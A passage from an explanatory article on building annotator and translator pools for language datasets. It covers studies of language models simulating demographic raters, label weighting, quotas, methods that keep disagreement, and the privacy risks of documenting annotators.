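where the sum covers the first four options. For the male profile, the gaps are 12, 8, 14 and 1 percentage points. They add up to 35, and a quarter of that is about 9, so the score is 0.91. A perfect match scores 1, and the worst possible mismatch scores 0.

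By the same formula, the answers without a profile score 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women, so both profiles helped here. But with the female profile, the model rated the comment as almost harmless, although one of the four women had chosen "very offensive". The men and women had the same average rating, so comparing averages would have hidden how differently their ratings were distributed. Four people are also very few to represent a group, and many texts in the study had only one Black or Asian rater.

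### Whom the profiles help and hurt

The 23 models had 4 to 70 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Occhipinti and colleagues used the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy ratings from Orlikowski's 2025 study. They dropped groups with too few members, including Hispanic and non-binary raters, which left 43,402 ratings by 971 people.

When given no profile, the models gave answers closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Part of this gap arose because White raters had supplied more ratings per text, and a wider range of ratings is easier to match. When the researchers kept one rating per group for each text, the gap between White and Black raters shrank but remained in every tuned model, and it mostly disappeared in the base models.

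Profiles brought base models slightly closer to every group. In tuned models, the kind people normally use, profiles slightly improved the match for White raters, men, and people with a college degree or only a high school education, but worsened it for women and for Asian, Black and graduate-educated raters. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did.

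The score fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, and 0.087 for Black women. The drop for Black women is equivalent to moving about a third of the model's probability one step further from their ratings.

The next table shows the likely reason. For people, it lists how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, and for tuned models, how far the profile moved the average rating. All figures are points on the five-point scale.

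| Group | Offensiveness, people | Offensiveness, models | Politeness, people | Politeness, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as everyone else did, but giving the models a female profile raised their ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers a stereotype of the group instead of reproducing its judgment.

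Some of the damage occurred because the models' offensiveness ratings were already too high. The Black profile moved them in the right direction, but any upward move made the match worse. A developer could correct a general error like that, and comparing two profiles with each other removes it, but the results are still poor. The models put Black raters' offensiveness ratings 0.42 points above White raters', compared with a gap of 0.28 among people. They put Black raters' politeness ratings 0.19 points below White raters', when those of real Black raters were 0.12 above. A developer without any Black raters could not tell which of the two results to trust.

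The human gaps are also uncertain, because the offensiveness ratings came from POPQUORN, which had few Black raters. The overall loss for Black raters is more certain, because it remained when the researchers repeatedly resampled both raters and models.

### Stronger models exaggerate too

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested newer commercial models on 1,000 ratings from each of the two POPQUORN rating tasks. When GPT-5.2 was given an age profile, its estimates of the age groups' average offensiveness ratings were off by more than 19 percentage points, about the same as without a profile. For people aged 50 and over, they were off by 28 points. Correcting the estimates with a small sample of human ratings reduced the average error to between 4 and 6 points. For politeness, the model's uncorrected estimates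 were nearly as accurate as the corrected ones.

Models given a person's profile also exaggerate differences between groups in opinion surveys. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave two Claude models and two Llama models the profiles of real respondents to American and international surveys. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The more capable models did not exaggerate less.

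Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same profile. On the American survey, the best model only tied with the table. On the international survey, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The models reproduced the answers of a whole population reasonably well.

### Estimating a group's average

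A researcher can ask a model what a group thinks instead of asking it to answer as a member of that group. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. It compared their answers with the actual percentage among at least 50 members of the group who had rated the comment for themselves. Other people, from inside and outside the group, also estimated this percentage.

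Amin and colleagues divide the systematic error in guessing how a group would react into two parts, which they call the Wide Lens and the Clear Lens. The first is misjudging who is in the group. An older person asked how Generation Z would react to the slang word "slay" may think only of the young people they know. The second is misreporting the judgment of the people they have in mind. The same person may find the word violent and assume that young people do too.

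If the two errors are a and b, the squared error is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Two errors of 10 points in the same direction therefore give a squared error of 400, compared with 200 if the last term is zero. Amin and colleagues expect outsiders' two errors to be in the same direction, because the same social background causes both. A model's errors may be less closely linked if they come from different stages of training.

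The evidence for this is indirect. Women's guesses about men were much worse than men's guesses about themselves, while men's guesses about women were affected less. The model's error was fairly steady. But the experiment measured total error, so it can't show how much each part contributed to it.

The GPT models that Amin and colleagues tested gave more accurate estimates than a single person did for all three groups. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. The model does well in this comparison mainly because an average of so few labels is unreliable. If half of all women find a comment toxic, the average of three to five yes-or-no answers is typically off by 22 to 29 percentage points. Asking the model repeatedly improves its estimate little because it tends to repeat the same error, while a larger sample of women keeps getting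 more accurate.

Amin and colleagues expect models to do best when the group is broad, when the budget allows only a few labels, or when the only available people are from outside the group. They expect people to remain better for small or narrowly defined groups. On 350 chatbot conversations, the error of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rose as the group became more specific, and was larger for Black raters than for White raters.

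Letting a model reason at length often made its estimates worse. Its reasoning tended to shift from predicting how people would react to a comment to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

### Replacing a group or estimating its average

If women and men mostly agree, a good estimate of the whole population's average is also a good estimate for each group, so a model can estimate women's average well without having learned anything specific about women. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could identify the comments on which men and non-binary people differ. People did this significantly better than most of the models.

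This largely reconciles their results with those of Occhipinti and colleagues. The evidence supports using a model for a rough estimate of a large group's average when the alternative is one or two labels per item, but not adding simulated members of a missing group to a dataset. Anyone who later compared men's and women's labels in such a dataset could find a difference that exists only in the model, like the 0.16-point difference in the offensiveness test. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, calls these simulation methods "methodologically limited".

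Even an estimate of a group's average needs checking against real members of the group. The groups most often missing from annotator pools are small, and these are the groups for which models tend to do worse and researchers have the least human data. For example, Occhipinti and colleagues could not score the Hispanic profile because their data had too few Hispanic raters.

### The Ghost Annotator

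Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, looked for groups whose judgments models fail to match even without a profile. They had four small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) label four datasets of abusive language, then picked out the cases where a model chose a label that no human annotator had given. They summarised how unusual each model's labels were in these cases by the three quartiles of a statistical score, and called this summary the "Ghost Annotator". They made a similar summary for each person in the 21-country offensiveness dataset described earlier, and identified the quarter of people whose summaries were most like the model's.

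If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would fall in that quarter. Among men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, the figure was about 21% to 22% when the model's summary came from any of the other three datasets. Among women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, it was 28% to 29%. The young African men were the largest group in the pool, with 169 members, so Lai and colleagues infer that adding more annotators from a group will not by itself bring models closer to it. They suggest the cause lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, because African views may be scarce in the huge amounts of text it uses, much of which comes from the web.

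However, the gap is only about six fewer men than expected out of 169, which could easily be chance, especially since this was the lowest of ten groups. When the model's summary came from the 21-country dataset itself, the figure for these men ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model. Lai and colleagues stress that the other results were nearly identical across models. Some of that consistency may come from the calculation, though, because those percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if each person is counted four times, perhaps once per model.

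The conclusion about pool size doesn't follow either. Lai and colleagues did not train the models on this pool's labels, so its size could not have affected them. A proper test would be to train one copy of a model on labels from many African annotators and another on labels from few.

Pretraining remains a plausible cause, but all four models had also been tuned afterward, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Occhipinti and colleagues compared base and tuned models, and their results suggest that tuning may be one reason profiles help some groups and hurt others.

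### Do models agree more than people do?

A pool of several language models would be of limited use if they all gave the same ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found signs of this in ratings of 720 pairs of chatbot answers. The 33 graduate students had agreement scores of 0.43 to 0.48, while pairs of language models scored 0.75 to above 0.8.

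Some of that agreement was almost guaranteed, because several of the pairs were the base and tuned versions of the same model. The researchers also inferred each model's preference from how well it predicted each of the two answers. Models trained on similar text may predict the same answers well even if they would rate the answers' quality differently. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

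More recent studies have found less difference between people and models. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three language models judged the stance of 200 texts. The average correlation was 0.77 among the people and 0.79 among the models.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with three people, all applying the same written rules to texts from 14 political science studies. Nearly all the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the people. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, on the tasks where people agreed more, two models disagreed on about 12% of texts and two people on about 13%. On the other tasks, two models disagreed on about 15% and two people on about 25%. If these estimates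 are right, models are more uniform than people mainly where the rules leave room for interpretation, which is also where a varied pool matters most.

The three people were the authors, all doctoral students at Harvard. The models matched them better than 165 American crowd workers did. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this partly to crowd workers paying less attention, but the models may also read texts more like doctoral students than like the public.

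Using different models adds some variety. In experiments by Amin and colleagues, averaging similar-sized models from different developers reduced error modestly, but the mixture was often worse than the best single model.

Uniform labels can nevertheless make good training data. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels beat those trained on 3,800 human labels in three of four comparisons. The GPT-trained classifiers were also more confident when wrong, making 11% to 30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. The test labels came from six people living in Germany, most of them white, so the result shows that GPT-5.2 can replace that kind of pool, but not that it can represent the immigrants the comments are about.

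### One model in place of two translators

A model that writes or translates text also supplies the wording. One model could translate the 4,000 sentences of the Faroese-Danish dataset far more cheaply than two people could, and it could produce several versions of each sentence. It would also follow a spelling guide or glossary more consistently.

A dataset builder who replaced two translators with a language model would lose what little variation the two provide. In Kunz's 2026 experiment, English text translated by a single model had a much smaller vocabulary than text first written in English. Hundreds of other projects may also use the same model to translate, and its tendencies would recur in all their datasets, whereas a different pair of translators would have different tendencies.

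Using several models instead of one may not help much. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared the English answers of 21 models with what people in several countries said they preferred, and found that the answers matched only 41% of those preferences. The answers were too alike for common training methods to learn the missing preferences from them. The study looked at chatbot answers, so the figure may not apply to translation.

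In a small language, a model may also produce forms that nobody uses, whereas even a fluent speaker's unusual phrasing is something a speaker would write. One way to limit this risk is to have the model translate only into the larger language, as Scalvini, Debess and colleagues did when they paired existing human-written Faroese sentences with English machine translations. Any odd phrasing from the model is then in the English.

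## How to widen, weight and document a pool

If simulated annotators can't reliably replace a missing group, a dataset builder has to recruit real people or make better use of those already in the pool. Whom to recruit depends on why the builder wants their judgments. For raters of chatbot answers, Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training a model on raters' choices.)

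Under extension, raters apply the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer has time for. The best raters are therefore people who decide as the developer would, and a representative pool would defeat the purpose. OpenAI took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

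When raters serve as evidence, they help the developer find something out, so the right pool depends on the question. To check whether a dose of medicine is correct, the developer needs pharmacists, who would do better than a cross-section of the public. A pool used to find out whether a community considers a word offensive should resemble that community, as in a poll, because the community's opinion is what is being measured.

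When raters act as an authority, their choices count because of who they are, whether or not they have special knowledge. Coyne compares such a pool to a small legislature and suggests using one to decide, for example, whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. The pool has this authority only if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer accepts their decisions. People who join a paid-survey site have selected themselves, so a pool of them isn't a random sample even if it has the right share of every age group.

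Coyne also separates representation from diversity. A representative pool includes groups in rough proportion to their share of the population, while a diverse pool includes a wide range of people, whatever the proportions. If 2% of a chatbot's users are blind, a representative pool of 50 has one blind rater. A developer looking for harms that sighted people overlook might want ten of the 50 to be blind, but if all votes counted equally, blind raters would then have 20% of the vote, ten times their share of users.

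Mixing the roles can spoil a dataset. For instance, a builder who wants to measure community standards should not remove raters for disagreeing with the developer. Coyne recommends separate procedures for qualities such as tone, offensiveness and factual accuracy. Separate procedures cost more, and they leave open how to weigh the qualities when they conflict.

Experts can judge whether a translation keeps the meaning, but two experts' judgments are weak evidence of how speakers in the community would normally phrase it.

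### Quotas and caps

A quota fixes how many people to recruit from each group. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They aimed to balance the sample by gender, age, ethnicity, politics and country, but still recruited too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities.

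Quotas also become expensive when they combine traits. Two sexes, three age bands and three political leanings make 18 groups, or 180 people at ten per group. Dividing each group across four regions raises the total to 720 people. A builder can save money by setting a separate quota for each trait, but then nearly all the older people in the pool might be conservative.

A cap on how many items one person may rate helps prevent a few people from producing most of the ratings. Each participant in the same study rated only five chatbot answers, which gave 5,475 ratings for each quality, such as toxicity or helpfulness. If the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.05, the effective sample size is about 4,560 after adjusting for the design effect. It would have been about 920 if 55 people had rated 100 answers each. These effective sample sizes are calculated, and the study did not compare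 different caps.

The lower cap requires recruiting and instructing twenty times as many people. That may be acceptable for quick ratings but not for translation, where preparation can take days. A cap can also limit the size of the dataset in a small language. If only six qualified translators are available and each may translate at most 500 sentences, the dataset cannot exceed 3,000 sentences.

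### Weighting the labels

A builder who can't change the pool can count some people's labels more than others'. Each person's weight is

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

Suppose a pool has eight people under 40 and two who are older, while the target population is split evenly between the two age groups. Each younger person gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each older person gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If two of the younger people and one of the older people call a joke insulting, the unweighted share is 30%. The weighted share is (2 × 0.625 + 1 × 2.5)/10, or 37.5%.

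Weighting makes the estimate less stable. If one of the older people had answered differently, the result would have moved by 25 percentage points. This pool of ten has an effective size of 6.4 people by a standard formula, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

If the pool has no older people, their weight is 0.5/0, which is undefined, and there are no labels to multiply. If a quarter of the younger people call the joke insulting, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%, depending on how the older half would answer. The builder can merge the missing group with another, but that assumes the two would give the same answers.

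*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* tested weighting in a simulation. Half the population was more likely to find tweets offensive than the other half, but the pool had twice as many of the less sensitive people, so the method counted the more sensitive people's labels twice. A classifier trained on the adjusted labels estimated the share of people who would call a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a representative pool. Weighting hardly changed its yes-or-no predictions. For hate speech, which was rarer, weighting brought no clear gain across all tweets, though it seemed to help on those people disagreed about most.

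These are favourable conditions, because the simulation weighted people by the very trait that made them disagree, which a real builder rarely knows.

### Keeping the disagreement

Builders can also keep minority labels. The simplest method is to train a model on the spread of labels, so that if seven of ten people call a comment toxic, the model learns to predict 70% rather than just "toxic". *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports that this also made models better at choosing a single label, in a task where they identified how two pieces of text relate when no word such as "because" connects them.

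Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement. They trained seven language models on people's toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

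Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging did nearly as well, so a builder may not need a special method. Majority voting suits this data poorly because each answer had about three ratings on a five-point scale, and three people can easily choose three different points. The result in the last row is also unsurprising, since people disagreed on 85% of the answers, so the rule left little to train on.

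The way the researchers merged the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035, while averaging instead of voting lowered it by 0.071. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, assigned the scores and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

### Predicting each annotator

A more ambitious method is to predict how each person would label a new text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict individual people's labels, the spread of labels, or both. The system in Sorensen and Choi's *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) won overall. It gave a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B some demographic details about a person and, on average, between 16 and 35 of their earlier labels, then asked for their next label.

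The table gives the system's errors before and after Sorensen and Choi removed parts of it. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong predictions. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance from the person's rating, as a share of the whole scale.

| Task | People in the pool | Always predicting the commonest label | Full system | No demographics | Only one earlier label |
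|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 |

Using a person's earlier labels improved predictions on every task, while demographics helped slightly on irony and made no significant difference elsewhere. This agrees with Orlikowski's 2025 study. The gain on irony was small, and no other team did significantly better on that task than always predicting the most common label. A different system did best on the last two tasks, with errors of 0.080 and 0.124. Everyone in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well systems predict the labels of new annotators.

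Interest in these methods has continued. EXIST, a 2026 competition on sexism in memes and videos, drew 122 teams. Of their 1,306 entries, 40% predicted the spread of annotators' labels instead of a single label.

Methods that predict individual annotators' labels are least accurate for the people whose views a majority vote would discard. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 such methods on 46 English datasets. On a five-point scale, the squared error was about 0.4 higher for a person whose disagreement with others was one standard deviation above average. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because people who label carelessly also disagree with others, and no method can predict careless labels.

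Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the number of labels a person had contributed made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Sorensen and Choi's result, but Sorensen and Choi tested the effect more directly, by removing labels from the same people. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people, and some of their methods predicted only averages.

They suggest that builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is good advice if the guidelines clear up misunderstandings. But if the guidelines train annotators to set aside their own opinions, the models will look more accurate only because the labels contain fewer opinions to predict.

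### Simulated juries

In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and others introduced in 2022, a model learns from the text, each annotator's labels and the annotators' demographics. The user then chooses the make-up of a panel, for example six women and six men, four of them Black. The model predicts how individual annotators who fit that description would vote, and their combined vote becomes the label.

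The advantage of jury learning is that somebody has to decide openly whose views count. With a majority vote, that depends on who was recruited, often without anyone noticing. But the user can't reliably fill a jury seat if nobody in the pool resembles the person it calls for, and errors in predicting dissenters carry over into the verdict. Coyne treats jury learning as an example of the authority model. A predicted jury seems to have a weaker claim to authority than a real panel, because none of the people whose votes are predicted has considered the case.

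### Giving raters a real choice

Diverse raters can express diverse preferences only if the answers they choose between differ. When someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement, some raters would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith and others a secular one. If every reply is secular, raters can't express a preference for a religious one, even if the pool is perfectly representative.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that when 21 models each wrote four separate answers to everyday requests, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values, and only 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. When the researchers, most of them at Meta, asked each model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods learned people's differing preferences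 better from such sets, even those written by a single model, than from answers by 21 models.

The team used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They balanced each country's raters by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so users can study how opinions differ. 44% of the choices include a written reason.

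Before collecting the dataset, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries and found wide differences in values within every country. Some of that spread is probably due to chance, because each person's score on a dimension came from at most about seven choices, if the questions were evenly divided. Someone choosing at random would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. The finding that the models' answers lacked variety is firmer, and recruiting more raters would not have fixed that problem.

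### Describing pictures instead of translating

For projects that collect text, changing the task can reduce the source language's influence in a way that adding translators can't. Kuwanto, Urua and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Translationese in Low-resource Languages*, tried to avoid the influence of English on text in Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Ibibio. They used 26 storyboards, series of pictures that tell a story, with an English sentence for each picture. In each language, two people translated the sentences. Two others read the storyboard in English, waited about an hour, and then described the pictures without seeing the English.

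Three native speakers per language compared 100 pairs of sentences for accuracy and 100 for fluency. The table shows how often they preferred each version. In the remaining cases they rated the two equally.

| Language | More accurate: description | More accurate: translation | More fluent: description | More fluent: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 22% | 78% | 60% | 40% |
| Swahili | 14% | 64% | 48% | 41% |
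| Yorùbá | 8% | 69% | 34% | 19% |
| Ibibio | 18% | 80% | 36% | 26% |

Descriptions did much worse on accuracy and better, by a smaller margin, on fluency. The fluency result for Swahili could be chance (p = 0.11), and the judges agreed only slightly about fluency, scoring 0.16 where 0 is chance. Since only two people wrote each version, the describers in a given language may have been better writers. That is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the results went in the same direction in all four languages.

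The method suits projects that need natural sentences better than those that need exact translation pairs. Someone has to draw the pictures and prepare the writers, and the method can't easily produce legal or technical prose. It also doesn't solve the problem of a small pool, because sentences from two describers still reflect only two people's habits.

### Second translations and separate test writers

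Kuwanto and colleagues let translators offer more than one version of a sentence. The two Yorùbá translators produced 1,448 translations of 486 English sentences, or about three per sentence. Alternatives from one person are cheap and show which wordings that person accepts. Finding wordings that person would never think of takes a second translator and usually a second fee. That money is best spent on test data, where two independent translations of a few hundred sentences are enough to make scores depend less on one person's phrasing.

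Test data should also come from people who wrote none of the training data, because accuracy fell so much on unfamiliar writers in the 2019 experiments. In a pool of 50, a builder might reserve ten people for the test set, though the training data would then lose their variety. With only two translators, the builder can train a model on one person's sentences and test it on the other's, then swap them. Both translators need a random share of every kind of source text, or differences in difficulty will look like differences between the translators' styles.

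### What documentation can fix

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. A good data statement lets users judge whether the pool suits their purpose and makes later corrections, such as weighting, possible. Weighting requires each group's share of the pool, which builders usually have to work out by asking annotators for demographic details. The number of annotators and the share of the work each one did are just as useful, and builders can report both without demographic details.

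An anonymous code linking each item to the person who produced it is even more useful. With these codes, other researchers can calculate how much of the data came from a few people, adjust for strict and lenient raters, and test on writers who don't appear in the training data. A builder who doesn't save the codes may never be able to reconstruct them.

Documentation can't add missing speakers, and it can be wrong, as the conflicting accounts of the two Faroese translators show.

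Describing annotators also puts them at risk. *Beyond Consensus* lists invasion of privacy and misrepresentation of people's identities among the dangers of collecting demographics. In a small community, a few seemingly harmless details can identify someone. Suppose 1,000 speakers of a language live in a city. If half are women, 30% of those women are in a given age band, 40% of that group have a degree and 5% of those graduates do translation work, the full description fits only three people, and their friends would know which one took the annotation job.

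Describing the pool only as a group, as GENDIS does, protects two people much less than it protects twenty, because anyone who knows one of the two can work out the other's details. Item codes add to the risk. If someone recognises who contributed a single label or sentence, the code links that contributor to everything else they contributed. This matters most for labels on political or sexual content.

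A dataset builder can reduce the risk of identifying annotators by publishing the details most relevant to the language, such as first language, dialect and years spent in the region, and leaving out exact age, employer and degree. The builder can share more sensitive details with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Annotators should see the exact wording before publication and be free to change it, and some may prefer to be named and credited.

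### Starting with two translators

A project that can afford only two translators has little use for quotas, caps or weights. It should first decide whose language the data should represent, and for what use, because that determines which two people to hire. Two experienced translators with the same training may be fine for a tool that handles official prose, but for everyday language it is better to hire two people from different regions or generations, even if one has a less impressive CV.

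Both translators should then independently translate the same 200 or so sentences, before anyone gives them a glossary or asks them to agree on a style. Their work can later serve as a test set with two translations per sentence. The project should also pay perhaps ten other speakers, from groups the translators don't belong to, to spend an hour marking whatever they would say differently. Before most of the translating is done, these readers can point out words that half the country never uses, though ten people are too few to measure how common each variant is.
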